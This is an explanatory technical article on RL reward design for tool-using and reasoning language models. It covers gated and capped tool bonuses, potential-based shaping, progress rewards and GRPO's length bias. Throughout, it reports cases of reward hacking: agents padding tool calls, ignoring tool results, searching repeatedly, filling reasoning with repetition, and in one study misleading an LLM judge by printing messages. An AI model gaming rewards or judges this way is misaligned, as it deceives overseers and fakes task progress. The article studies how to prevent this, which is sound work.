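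A precision term still rewards a model's tool calls rather than its final answers. Dariani and colleagues also trained models first on worked examples and then with the F1 reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reward stage raised F1 for tool choice from 94.8 to 95.9 percent, but the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5 to 64.0 percent. For two other models, that share rose by 2.5 and 3 points. With 200 test questions, none of these changes is large enough to be sure of, but they show that better calls do not guarantee better answers. Rewarding the answers too did not help here, because the automatic check counted only exact figures as correct. Only 57 percent of the reported numbers matched exactly, though 92 percent were within 1 percent of the right value.

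The larger obstacle is the need for a reference list. Developers can write one for chemistry questions built from a fixed set of tools, but an open web search can succeed by many routes, so using a list would penalize an agent for finding a route the developer had not thought of.

### Bonuses paid only for right answers

When there is no reference list, developers often use a gated bonus, which rewards tool use only if the final answer is correct. Without a gate, even a tiny bonus can come to dominate the agent's behavior. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides and gave it a reward of 0.01 for each successful step. The tool for reviewing slides always returned success, so the agent came to call almost nothing else and collected 0.35 in one attempt. The developers also blamed other settings, including the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model.

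Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a gate directly. They trained a model to read two long answers to a question and choose the better one, with search tools for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. A right choice earned 1. Choosing suitable tools earned up to 0.5 more, but only if the final choice was right. They then trained versions with parts of the reward removed:

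- With the gate removed, the model searched excessively, both in training and in tests. It could earn the bonus even when it chose the wrong answer.
- With the bonus removed, so that only the right choice counted, the model avoided its tools and became less accurate. Hu and colleagues call this "lazy searching".
- With the bonus doubled to 1 and the gate kept, accuracy did not change significantly.

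The paper presents the searching as training curves, without call counts, so it doesn't show how large the excess was. Hu and colleagues also say they have not fully eliminated reward hacking.

When a gate gives the bonus only for right answers, a useless call adds p × b to the agent's expected reward, where p is its chance of a right answer and b is the bonus. An agent that fails most of the time therefore gains little from padding, while one that nearly always succeeds gets almost the full bonus. In the example of the sixteen searches, using all 16 gave an expected reward of 1.16 with an ungated bonus of 0.01 per search. With a gate, the figure is still 1.16 after rounding. In Hu and colleagues' task, a model that guesses between the two answers is right half the time, so the gate only halves the bonus it can expect from a suitable search whose results it ignores.

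When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, an ungated bonus for tool use still trains the model to make more calls. A gated bonus, given only for successful attempts, has no effect in that group. But when every attempt succeeds, a gated bonus encourages extra calls just as an ungated one does. The gate therefore stops the bonus from encouraging extra calls on hard questions but not on easy ones, where needless calls are most likely.

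Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, measured the effect of a gated bonus on an agent that answered questions about where objects were in photographs and could zoom in on part of the picture. The bonus rewarded right answers that used the tool at least once. At the start the agent zoomed in during about 20 percent of attempts, and with the bonus this rose to 100 percent. Accuracy reached 59.9 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for a version trained without the bonus, which had almost stopped zooming. On a separate test of depth perception, the version with the bonus scored 74.5 percent and the version without it scored 76.7 percent.

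Kim and colleagues also looked at where the agents zoomed. Partway through training, the version with the bonus zoomed about three times as often per question, but it kept returning to much the same parts of the picture, so it didn't gather much more evidence.

A gated bonus can even lead to wrong answers. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used a zoom tool. The bonus increased the number of questions the model answered correctly only with the tool, but also the number it got wrong with the tool and would have answered correctly without it. A newer model that could already use the tool behaved much the same with and without the bonus.

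Some developers therefore try to judge each call. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which only about half of the correct answers came with at least one image crop showing what the question asked about. They multiply the bonus by the share of calls that were helpful, so a useless crop lowers the reward. This acts as a precision term but needs no reference list. However, the model judges its own calls, under separate instructions, so training could also teach it to judge them too generously.

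*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives no reward for tool calls and lowers the reward for those that a separate language model judges unnecessary. This removes the incentive to make extra calls, but a call counts as unnecessary if "a competent model" could have managed without the tool. A small model in training may therefore be penalized for using a calculator on sums that it cannot do unaided. Another approach is to reward the evidence that a search finds instead of the search itself.

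### LexiHorizon's capped bonus

A cap limits the reward an agent can get from needless calls. *LexiHorizon* combines a cap with a gate, for an agent whose search engine is sensitive to wording. A sensible query may fail because it uses the wrong version of a name, so the developers wanted the agent to keep trying.

A language model gives each answer a grade y of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer earns 0.9y. Each tool call adds 0.5 percent of that amount, up to 15 percent.

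A correct answer therefore earns 0.9 × 1.015 = 0.9135 after 3 calls and 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 after 30, before any penalty for repetition or bad formatting.

| Tool calls | Correct answer (y = 1) | Mostly correct answer (y = 0.75) | Wrong answer (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.6750 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9135 | 0.6851 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9450 | 0.7088 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.0350 | 0.7763 | 0 |
| 55 | 1.0350 | 0.7763 | 0 |

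An agent that finds the answer in 3 calls can thus get another 0.1215 in reward by making 27 calls it doesn't need. The gate doesn't prevent this, because the answer is already right, so only the cap limits the extra reward.

The bonus is small enough that the agent can't make up for a worse answer with more calls. Even after 30 calls, a mostly correct answer gets a lower reward than a correct one with no calls. But the bonus can distort the agent's choice when it has to weigh its chances of answering correctly. If its answer would otherwise be wrong, a 90 percent chance of a correct answer with 3 calls would have the same expected reward as a 79 percent chance with 30. The agent would give up almost 11 percentage points of accuracy to make 27 more calls.

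*LexiHorizon* also deducts 0.05 for each repetition it detects, up to 0.5. One repetition cancels the bonus for about 11 calls, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the same query. It still gains by padding with differently worded queries, which are hard to distinguish from the persistence the developers wanted. The reward also has an overall ceiling, which the paper doesn't specify. If the ceiling were 1, a correct answer would reach it at the 23rd call, before the bonus reached its cap.

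The bonus covers at most 30 calls per question, but the trained agent averaged 54.9 in tests. Many of the extra calls may have been useful, since the questions were hard. Another version, whose working memory filled up because it kept all its old search results, averaged 29.5 calls and was less accurate on all three tests. Both versions had the same bonus, and the developers did not train one without it, so the results don't show whether the bonus improved the agent.

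### Why the same reward leads to too much searching or too little

Studies that reward only right answers report opposite effects on tool use:

| Study | Task | Tool use before | Tool use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | Facts about pictures, with web search | 71 to 86% of questions | 99 to 100% of questions |
| Zeng and colleagues | Competition mathematics, with Python | 2.2 calls per problem | 6.8 calls per problem |
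| Kim and colleagues | Positions of objects in photographs, with zoom | About 20% of attempts | About 2% of attempts |
| *DeepEyesV2* | Questions about images, with Python | Occasional code, often faulty | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Choosing between two long answers, with search | Not reported | The model avoids its tools |

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition that separates these cases. An agent gains from a call if the increase in its chance of success, multiplied by the reward for a right answer, is greater than the added penalty for the call. If there is no penalty, any increase is enough, as with the sixteen searches. If a call lowers the chance of success, for instance because the model handles the tool badly, the reward discourages the call.

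The main consideration, then, is whether calls help the model at its current stage of training. Before any training, the model behind *ProMMSearchAgent* answered 20.9 percent of one set of questions without tools and 34.2 percent with them, so searching helped from the start. Zooming added little in a test by Kim and colleagues, since a photograph already contains the positions of its objects. When they banned it entirely, accuracy fell only from 59.2 to 58.1 percent. In *DeepEyesV2*, the code often failed to run, so the model did better without it.

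Zeng and colleagues found both effects in one model. Rewarding their largest model for right answers cut its calls on school mathematics from 1.0 to 0.5 per problem, where it already got 91 percent right without this training. On two sets of hard competition problems, its calls rose from 1.4 per problem to 3.2 on one set and 4.1 on the other. The reward was the same throughout, and the results differed because calls helped more on the competition problems.

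The result in Hu and colleagues' study is harder to explain, because searching would have made the model more accurate. A likely reason is that the model had only two answers to choose from, so it could earn full marks half the time by guessing without a search. That made the advantage of searching hard to detect until the model could search well. The bonus for using suitable tools rewarded the model for searching while it was still learning how.

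Length limits can also indirectly penalise tool use. Tool calls make an attempt longer, so if the developer counts every attempt that exceeds the limit as a failure, each call adds a risk of losing the whole reward. Kim and colleagues avoided this by leaving such attempts out of the comparison, but tool use still collapsed. They suspect that training favours the shorter route to an answer, though their experiments don't establish this.

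A fall in tool use isn't necessarily a problem. Kim and colleagues' model became more accurate even as it largely stopped zooming. Their best version, which scored 62.9 percent, had no bonus for using tools and also ended up zooming on only about 3 percent of attempts. It was instead rewarded for keeping its attempts varied during training. The same reward did not help a version that could not zoom, so they conclude that early practice with the tool taught the model something it could later use without zooming. This would be a reason to encourage tool use for a time, but not to keep rewarding it.

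### Ending the bonus, or doing without one

Developers can fade the bonus out during training. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several copies of itself, with extra rewards for working in parallel and for making sure that every copy finished. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so by the end of training the model could no longer earn a bonus for starting copies it did not need. The company published too little detail for others to reproduce the result or measure how much the fading contributed.

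*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model in two separate phases, rewarding tool use in the first and only right answers in the second. In the second phase the model still made three to five calls per question, while a model trained only on right answers made about one. The paper takes this as a sign that the model learned a lasting skill, but it could also be a habit that persisted because the second phase does not penalize calls. When the developers rewarded every call in the first phase, the model made many redundant ones, and when they rewarded only calls tied to a right answer, it made few.

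Worked examples can give a model its first practice with tools without rewarding it for calls. *DeepEyesV2* used them after its bonus failed. In Dariani and colleagues' study, training one model on examples alone raised its F1 for choosing tools from 85.6 to 93.5 percent, slightly more than the F1 reward achieved alone. It also produced more correct final answers, 65.5 percent against 60.0.

A developer can also choose the training questions instead of changing the reward. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, look for questions where a tool affects how often the model they are training succeeds. They stop the model partway through its reasoning and let it continue four times with a tool's result and four times without. They count the question as one the tool can repair if the result raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage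 points, and as one where the tool is harmful if the result lowers the rate by at least that much.

At the start of training, a tool can correct the model's answers to half of the questions and harms its answers to a quarter. The reward is simply 1 for a right answer, but the model still has a reason to learn to use the tool, which it often needs, and to avoid it when it misleads. Cui and colleagues measure the tool's effect again for each group of questions as the model improves, which adds less than 4 percent to the computing needed to generate attempts. They report better results than other tool-using models on a range of tests, although those models also differed in their training data.

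This method requires questions whose answers a program can check. A model trained this way can learn when a tool helps, but the reward doesn't penalize calls that make no difference.

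## Rewarding progress on a task instead of activity

A bonus for each tool call rewards an agent for searches that find needed facts, but also for repeating earlier searches, which brings it no closer to an answer. A gated bonus does the same whenever the final answer is right. Some developers therefore reward progress itself, which they have to define so that the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly for the same progress.

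### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but at first did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back, so it could keep collecting rewards for as long as the attempt lasted without reaching the goal.

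Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced this kind of failure to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids it, called potential-based shaping. The developer assigns a score to every state, or situation the agent can be in. At each step the agent receives the new state's score minus the old state's. In the notation of the course notes *Inverse RL*, the added reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the score, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, unless it is 1.

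Klassen illustrates the method with a loop of states that score 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, one lap gives these rewards:

| Step | Reward for gains only | Reward for the change in score |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 |
| From 6 to 9 | 3 | 3 |
| From 9 back to 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Whole lap | 9 | 0 |

Over a hundred laps, an agent rewarded only for gains earns 900, while an agent given the potential-based reward earns nothing, because it loses on the last step of each lap what it gained on the first three.

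With a discount factor of 0.9, the four rewards become 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9. After discounting, the lap again adds up to zero. A lap that starts from one of the other states does not, but this gives the agent no reason to go round, because each state's score is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on. Over an endless attempt, these rewards add up to minus the starting state's score, whatever the agent does.

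### What the theorem guarantees

The added reward comes to the same total for every policy, so it cannot change which policies are best, as Ng and colleagues proved. They also proved that if the added reward is not a difference in scores, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. A developer who knows the task well may still be able to use another form safely.

The guarantee covers only the best policy. Training may still fail to find that policy, or may find it no sooner, and a badly chosen score can slow training down. Any waste that the original reward encourages, such as the twelve wasted searches by the agent rewarded only for right answers, also remains.

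When attempts end and there is no discounting, every ending must also have the same score, usually zero. Suppose a developer scores each state by the number of searches so far. Each search raises the score by 1, so the reward has the right form, a change in score. If the developer resets the score to zero at the end, the agent loses all of this reward on its last step. Without the reset, the agent keeps a bonus of 1 for every search and is rewarded for activity.

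This rule creates a problem when training language models with the simplest version of GRPO, which scores each attempt as a whole. All attempts at a question start from the same state, so with the reset they all receive the same total shaping reward, which cancels out within the group. Shaping can help only if the training method gives separate credit to each step.

The four recent designs described below let the agent keep the reward it earns for progress, unlike potential-based shaping. This provides more training signal but loses the guarantee that potential-based shaping offers. Whether each design works depends on what it counts as progress.

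### Evidence that the agent uses

A search agent can be scored on how much useful evidence it finds, but it may then ignore that evidence. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent calls its tools in the right format and often answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They retrained an earlier search agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools and rewarded it only for correct format and answers. It then made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the tool that opens web pages. In another test, they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information.

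In the remedy, the agent must say after each tool call whether the results were helpful, and cite the documents that helped. The final reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation reward is +1 for a step if the verdict and the citations agree and the cited documents exist, and −1 otherwise. The program averages it over all steps after the first. An attempt with no tool calls gets 0.
- The evidence reward tests one verdict in each attempt. If the agent said "helpful", the program replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of that verdict falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent said "not helpful", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise.
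- The answer reward combines two grades, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. The first grade counts for more early in training, and the second takes over as accuracy improves.

Like the quiz that pupils in Dallas had to pass on each book, these rewards check whether the agent used what it read. The check is incomplete because swapping the documents tests the agent's verdict on them and not its answer. An agent could learn to judge documents well and still answer from memory, and the support grade would not reveal this if the remembered answer matched the evidence.

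The averaging also determines how the reward changes with tool use. The first tool call can add a third of a point through the citation reward alone, even on a question the agent could answer without help. After that, a useless search that the agent correctly marks as unhelpful leaves the citation average at +1, so extra searches carry no penalty.

On seven sets of questions, the agent scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher, according to a judge model. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, the agent's score fell by 1.7 points and DeepResearcher's fell by 7.1. The new agent had an advantage because it first learned from worked examples written by GPT-5, but a version trained only on those examples did much worse than either agent. The results show how the agents divided their calls among tools but not how many calls they made, so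 they are evidence that the new agent searched better, but not that it searched less.

### A list of necessary evidence

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, make useless calls costly. Their agent answers questions about pictures and can crop the picture, search by image or search by text. Before the main training, a stronger model looks at the agent's early attempts at each question and lists the facts that the answer requires, with a suitable tool for each. The reward, called NTEP-R, compares the agent's calls with this list. For a question that needs N facts, it is

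A reward for progress can be calculated as 0.5 × (0.7 × facts found + 0.3 × facts sought − 0.3 × calls off the list − 0.1 × repeated calls) / N. Facts found add more to the reward than facts sought, and calls off the list reduce it more than repeated calls.

The agent's reward for seeking facts counts each fact only once, however many calls the agent makes to look for it. The agent earns this reward in addition to the rewards for a right answer and correct formatting.

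If a question needs one fact and the agent finds it with one call, it earns 0.5. Each later call lowers the reward by 0.05 if the judge counts it as a repeat, or by 0.15 if the judge counts it as off the list. Inside the brackets, a second try after a failed search subtracts 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it succeeds, so it raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is better than one in seven. A flat penalty for every call would not distinguish a sensible retry from a search for something the agent already knows.

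Long and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for calls seeking a necessary fact, but no terms for finding the fact or repeating a call.

| Reward | Calls per question | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 3.11 | 58.0% | 69.6% |
| Right answers and seeking necessary facts | 5.36 | 34.6% | 55.5% |
| Right answers and full NTEP-R | 1.55 | 59.4% | 69.7% |

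The version in the middle row behaved much like the bicycle. Late in training, its reward for tool use climbed to about 1.6 while its reward for right answers collapsed. When asked for a video game's release date on the Nintendo Switch, it found the date with its first search and then searched for it eight more times. The agent with the full reward searched once and answered.

The comparison with the top row is less clean because that agent trained on about half as many questions. If the difference in data didn't matter much, the full reward halved the number of calls at the same overall accuracy. In a separate comparison that changed only the penalty for repeats, adding it cut redundant calls from 13.5 to 1.0 percent of the total.

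The trained agent did not use more turns when Long and colleagues raised the limit. With limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, it averaged between 1.545 and 1.549 calls per question, and its accuracy hardly changed. A developer would hope for this, since the agent in the example of the sixteen searches uses every turn it is allowed. But they changed the limit only after training, and an agent that averages one or two calls would seldom reach even the lowest limit. They also did not test the agent rewarded only for right answers this way, so the result doesn't show that that agent would have used the extra turns.

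### Quotations from a long document

Listing the necessary facts for thousands of questions is expensive. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, avoid it for a model that answers questions about a long document and quotes passages while it reasons. A second, frozen model measures how surprising each quotation is, once without the document and question and once with them. The reward is the share of the surprise that they remove:

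reward for a quotation = 1 − (surprise with the document and question) / (surprise without them).

Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the tokens. If it falls from 4 to 0.4, the quotation earns 0.9. A commonplace sentence earns less because the frozen model could largely have predicted it. The total is the average over all the different quotations, so adding more raises it only if they score above the existing average. The first quotation raises the reward because an attempt with none gets 0. A right answer earns 2, so a good quotation is worth up to half as much as the answer.

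An earlier version of this reward was based on the absolute fall in surprise. The model learned to quote wordy or obscure passages, whose surprise starts higher and so can fall further. Dividing the fall by the initial surprise reduced this incentive. On LongBench v2, a test with 503 questions about long texts, the larger of two models scored 32.4 percent with the absolute reward and 36.2 percent with the relative one.

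The same model scored 31.8 percent when trained only on answers and format, with the same instructions to quote. The gain of 4.4 points is about 22 questions. Repeating the test with other random seeds changed the LongR model's score by about a point, but this measures only variation in its answers, without accounting for differences between training runs.

An irrelevant quotation can also earn a positive reward, because any passage copied from the document becomes easier to predict once the frozen model has seen the document. Yu and colleagues placed two facts containing random identifiers in a document and asked about each in turn. The fact that answered the question always scored higher. Relevant evidence also scored higher than irrelevant rare names, figures and details in every case they tried. But the formula favours random identifiers because they are almost impossible to guess. An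 answer in ordinary prose might earn less than an irrelevant serial number from the same document, and adding the serial number would then raise the average.

The model does not seem to have exploited this. When it had to find one fact in a mass of unrelated text, it wrote about as much reasoning and cited about as many distractors as the model trained on answers alone.

### Penalties for repeated and empty actions

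In programming tasks a developer may not know in advance what evidence the agent needs, but can recognize some actions that never help. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combine three signals for an agent that works by typing commands. The first is +1 or −1 for whether the finished work passes its tests. The second is +1 or −1 for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a fault or repairing it, depending on whether the stage achieved its aim. The third is 0 for an ordinary step and −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules. The rules catch:

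1. the third run in a row of the same command;
2. a command that does nothing, such as a timed wait;
3. a command that only prints fixed text;
4. a script that only prints fixed text;
5. a turn before the last one in which the agent takes no action;
6. a command that the agent runs again in the same stage without having changed anything.

The third signal is never positive, so the agent cannot collect it by performing steps that look good. The signals combine as follows:

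| Final tests | Stage achieved its aim | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Yes | 1.5 | −1 |
| Pass | No | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fail | Yes | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fail | No | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty therefore matters most in successful attempts, where rewarding only the result would reinforce the padding along with the useful work. It adds nothing in an attempt where everything has failed. The training uses the stage and rule signals only on tasks where none of a group's attempts pass or at least 75 percent do, because the final result alone gives little guidance on those tasks.

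The stage signal needs the rules because a language model judges some of the stages. Wang and colleagues trained a version without the rules, and it soon learned to mislead the judge by printing messages and rereading the same files. It repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than the model before training, while the version with the rules almost never repeated them. It also made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the version with the rules and solved fewer of the 500 problems in a standard programming test, 49.4 percent against 56.0 percent. Each version had only a short training run, so the size of the gap in scores is uncertain, but the repeated commands are unlikely to be due to chance.

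The rules penalize only the kinds of padding their designers anticipated. An agent that reads a different irrelevant file each time breaks none of them. GRPO can even reward such steps slightly, because it compares each step with the average for its stage, and penalized steps lower that average.

Another risk is that the agent, which writes its own plan before it starts, could set stages that are easy to complete, much as a contractor can negotiate a generous target cost. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues reward the planning only for the final result. In one chess programming task, the share of stages achieved rose from 2 of 8 before training to 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and finally 5 of 5, when the program passed all its tests. The share rose even while the final result was still a failure, although the agent was also writing shorter plans.

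### What a progress reward needs

All four designs depend on something that the developer already knows or is willing to let another model decide.

| Design | What a further useless step earns | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use | Nothing, if the agent marks the results as unhelpful | Reference answers, a judge, and a model that writes misleading passages |
| NTEP-R | A loss of 0.05 to 0.15, divided by the number of necessary facts | Reference answers, a list of facts for each question, and a judge |
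| LongR | A gain or a loss, depending on how the quotation compares with the average | Reference answers and a frozen model |
| Lean4AgenticRL | The same as a useful step in that stage, or a penalty if it breaks a rule | Tests for each task, the six rules, and models that divide the work into stages and judge them |

Reference answers are available for quiz questions and many programming tasks, but not for open research, where nobody knows the answer or what evidence it requires. A list of facts can also be too narrow, as the reference lists of tool calls for chemistry questions were. The model that wrote the lists for NTEP-R had to fill in missing steps for 38 percent of the questions because the agent's early attempts had failed.

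Judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Long and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 cases and found 97 percent agreement. For *Lean4AgenticRL*, a separate model reviewed 5,912 verdicts on stages and disagreed with 4.84 percent. These figures describe only the attempts that the reviewers saw. A kind of mistake that is rare at first can become more common during training if it earns a reward, as happened when the agent without the six rules learned to mislead its judge.

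## Finding hidden rewards for longer reasoning

Training can unintentionally reward a model for writing more tokens. The cause may be the reward formula, the arithmetic of the training method, or a judge that prefers long answers. But reasoning can also grow longer as a model improves, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did while it was becoming far more accurate, so rising length alone doesn't prove that training rewards length. A developer has to check whether the extra tokens earn reward by helping the model reach right answers or earn it even when they don't help.

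### A reward that made long failures cheaper

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted to control the length of reasoning, not just increase it. They first trained two models on high-school competition mathematics, where the only reward was 1 for a right answer. Both models' reasoning grew until it reached the length limit. Training accuracy then fell because many attempts hit the limit before reaching an answer.

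They then made the reward depend on length as well, within a limit of 14,336 tokens per response. A right answer earned 2 if it was very short, falling to 1 near the limit. A wrong answer earned −10 if it was very short, rising to 0 near the limit. An attempt that reached the limit earned −10. They wanted the model to be brief when it could solve a question and think for longer when it could not.

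But this also rewards padding. Suppose extra tokens don't change the chance p of a right answer. Stretching an attempt from very short to almost the limit lowers the reward for a right answer by 1 and raises the reward for a wrong one by 10. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever 10 × (1 − p) is greater than p, or when p is below about 91 percent. If the model gets a question right half the time, padding raises its expected reward from −4 to 0.5.

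At first, the new reward kept length and training accuracy steadier than the plain reward had, and test scores improved. But with enough training, the model began to fill its reasoning on hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues saw the strongest pressure towards length when training accuracy was low, as expected from the calculation above.

The remedy was a penalty for repetition. When a sequence of 40 tokens has already appeared in the response, each token in the repeat gets −0.05. Near the middle of the permitted length, 1,000 extra tokens in a wrong answer raise the reward by about 1.1, but if those tokens are copies of earlier ones, the penalties add up to 50. Of two runs that otherwise used the same reward, the one with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better test scores.

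The penalty worked best when it fell on the repeated tokens, so that the training signal reflected where the repetition occurred. Yeo and colleagues did this by discounting the penalty, so that it counted less for tokens further before the repetition. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 55.7 percent without the discount and 58.0 percent with a discount factor of 0.999. The gain is small and comes from a single comparison, but the discount needed no extra resources.

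A check for identical sequences misses padding that doesn't repeat the same words, and it can penalize a model for restating a long equation that it needs. A developer could remove the incentive to pad by giving wrong answers the same reward at every length, but this would also remove the encouragement to think longer about hard questions. A compromise is to make the reward for wrong answers rise less with length. If it rose by only 1 from the shortest answer to the longest, padding would increase the expected reward only on questions the model has less than a 50 percent chance of getting right.

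Yeo and colleagues also counted how often the model wrote "alternatively", as a rough sign that it was trying a new approach. The count fell as repetition increased, so a drop may indicate that problem. But a high count doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The count rose in other runs where they discounted the reward for right answers, because the model gave up on approaches too quickly. With the heaviest discount, the model scored 47.9 percent on MATH-500, down from 50.4 percent before this training.

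### A bonus for every token

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried a blunter reward:

reward = (length / maximum length) + 1 for a right answer, or − 1 for a wrong one.

Each extra token adds the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model can make up for lost accuracy by writing more, even though a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Lengthening a response from half the maximum to almost the maximum adds 0.5 to the reward. Since a right answer adds 2 more than a wrong one, the model could lose 25 percentage points of accuracy and still get the same reward.

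Chen and colleagues compared this bonus for length with four other ways of encouraging longer reasoning. Two trained the model on questions or responses selected so that a right answer was longer than a wrong one. Another left out responses that hit the length limit, and the last rewarded words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", "verify" and "however", up to 20 per response. All five made the responses longer, and the bonus for length had the largest effect. Accuracy fell under all of them except the reward for particular words.

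As responses grew longer, fewer finished within the limit, and an unfinished response has no answer to grade. The share of completed responses is therefore one of the first figures to check when length is rising. A rise in average length doesn't by itself show a problem, because a model may have good reasons to write more.

Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause. Two of their other training runs, both without a bonus for length, support this. One large model's accuracy on the hard 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 2 to 37 percent while its responses grew much longer. A small model that had already learned to reason at length from another model's examples improved from 29 to 39 percent while its responses became slightly shorter, a change that a reward for length would have discouraged.

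### Training on format and length alone

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that rewarded length and never checked the answers. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong in mathematics, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. It earned 1 for putting a valid mathematical expression in the box reserved for the final answer, whether or not the expression was correct. The rest of the reward depended on x, the length as a share of the limit:

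- up to half the limit, 1 − (1 − 2x)², which rises from 0 to 1;
- beyond half the limit, 1 − 2(2x − 1)², which falls from 1 to −1.

If the format was wrong, the total could not exceed 0.

The table compares the three rewards for length. It leaves out the repetition penalty and attempts that reach the limit.

| Length as a share of the limit | Yeo and colleagues: right / wrong | Chen and colleagues: right / wrong | Xin and colleagues: any answer in valid format |
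|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 2.00 / −10.00 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 / −8.54 | 1.25 / −0.75 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 / −5.00 | 1.50 / −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 / −1.46 | 1.75 / −0.25 | 1.50 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 / 0.00 | 2.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the reward in the last column gives the model a reason to stop well short of the limit even when it is failing. When Xin and colleagues moved the peak from half the limit to the limit itself, responses quickly grew towards the limit and many were cut off. The rule about format still applied in that run, so it was not enough to control the length. When they tried Chen and colleagues' bonus for every token, 52.9 percent of responses were cut off by the 54th training step. A peak at 40, 60 or 80 percent of the limit worked about as well as one at half. A peak at 10 percent made the responses shrink, and accuracy eventually declined.

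When the reward for length peaked at half the limit, the model averaged 56.8 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0 percent when it was rewarded for right answers and 36.6 percent before training. The gap between the two trained versions is two questions on the AIME, 11 on MATH-500 and two on the third test, so it is weak evidence that the reward for length was better. When the reward had the same peak but followed straight lines instead of curves, the model averaged 51.0 percent, slightly below the 51.6 percent it reached with a reward for format alone.

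Xin and colleagues found that before training, the model could already solve 94 percent of MATH-500 when given 64 attempts at each problem. Training hardly changed that figure under any of the rewards. The model had the knowledge and needed to use it more reliably, so rewarding format and length was enough to improve its mathematics without anyone checking its answers. They expect little benefit for a model that lacks this ability. A model could also earn the full reward by writing 1,536 tokens of nonsense followed by a boxed answer.

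To look for padding, Xin and colleagues measured the longest passage that appeared twice in a response, as a share of the whole response. The share was high at the start of training, when the model often wrote several answer boxes in a row, but it fell within 15 steps and stayed low. Some repetition remained. One published response works through the same few lines of algebra again and again, each time promising to solve the problem "step by step". They accept that models may exploit the length reward this way.

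Their result is consistent with the earlier ones, because the reward stopped increasing with length at a point the model could easily reach. It still encouraged the model to stretch an easy answer to about 1,536 tokens. The run was also fairly short, with response lengths reported over about 100 steps, while Yeo and colleagues saw repetition only after enough training. A developer who wants to reward length should also stop increasing the reward at a length the model can easily reach, and should check for repetition throughout training.

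### How GRPO spreads a penalty over more tokens

A developer who never mentions length in the reward may still favour it through the training method. In its original form, GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to an update by the attempt's length. Leaving out the limits on how far one update can change the model, training maximizes

(1/G) × Σᵢ [ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ Aᵢ × rᵢₜ ]

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of attempt i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its score relative to the group. The last term, rᵢₜ, is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. Dividing by |oᵢ| makes each token count for less in a longer attempt.

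Take a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, so that the scores are +1 and −1.

| Attempt | Weight per token, divided by its own length | Weight per token, divided by a fixed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

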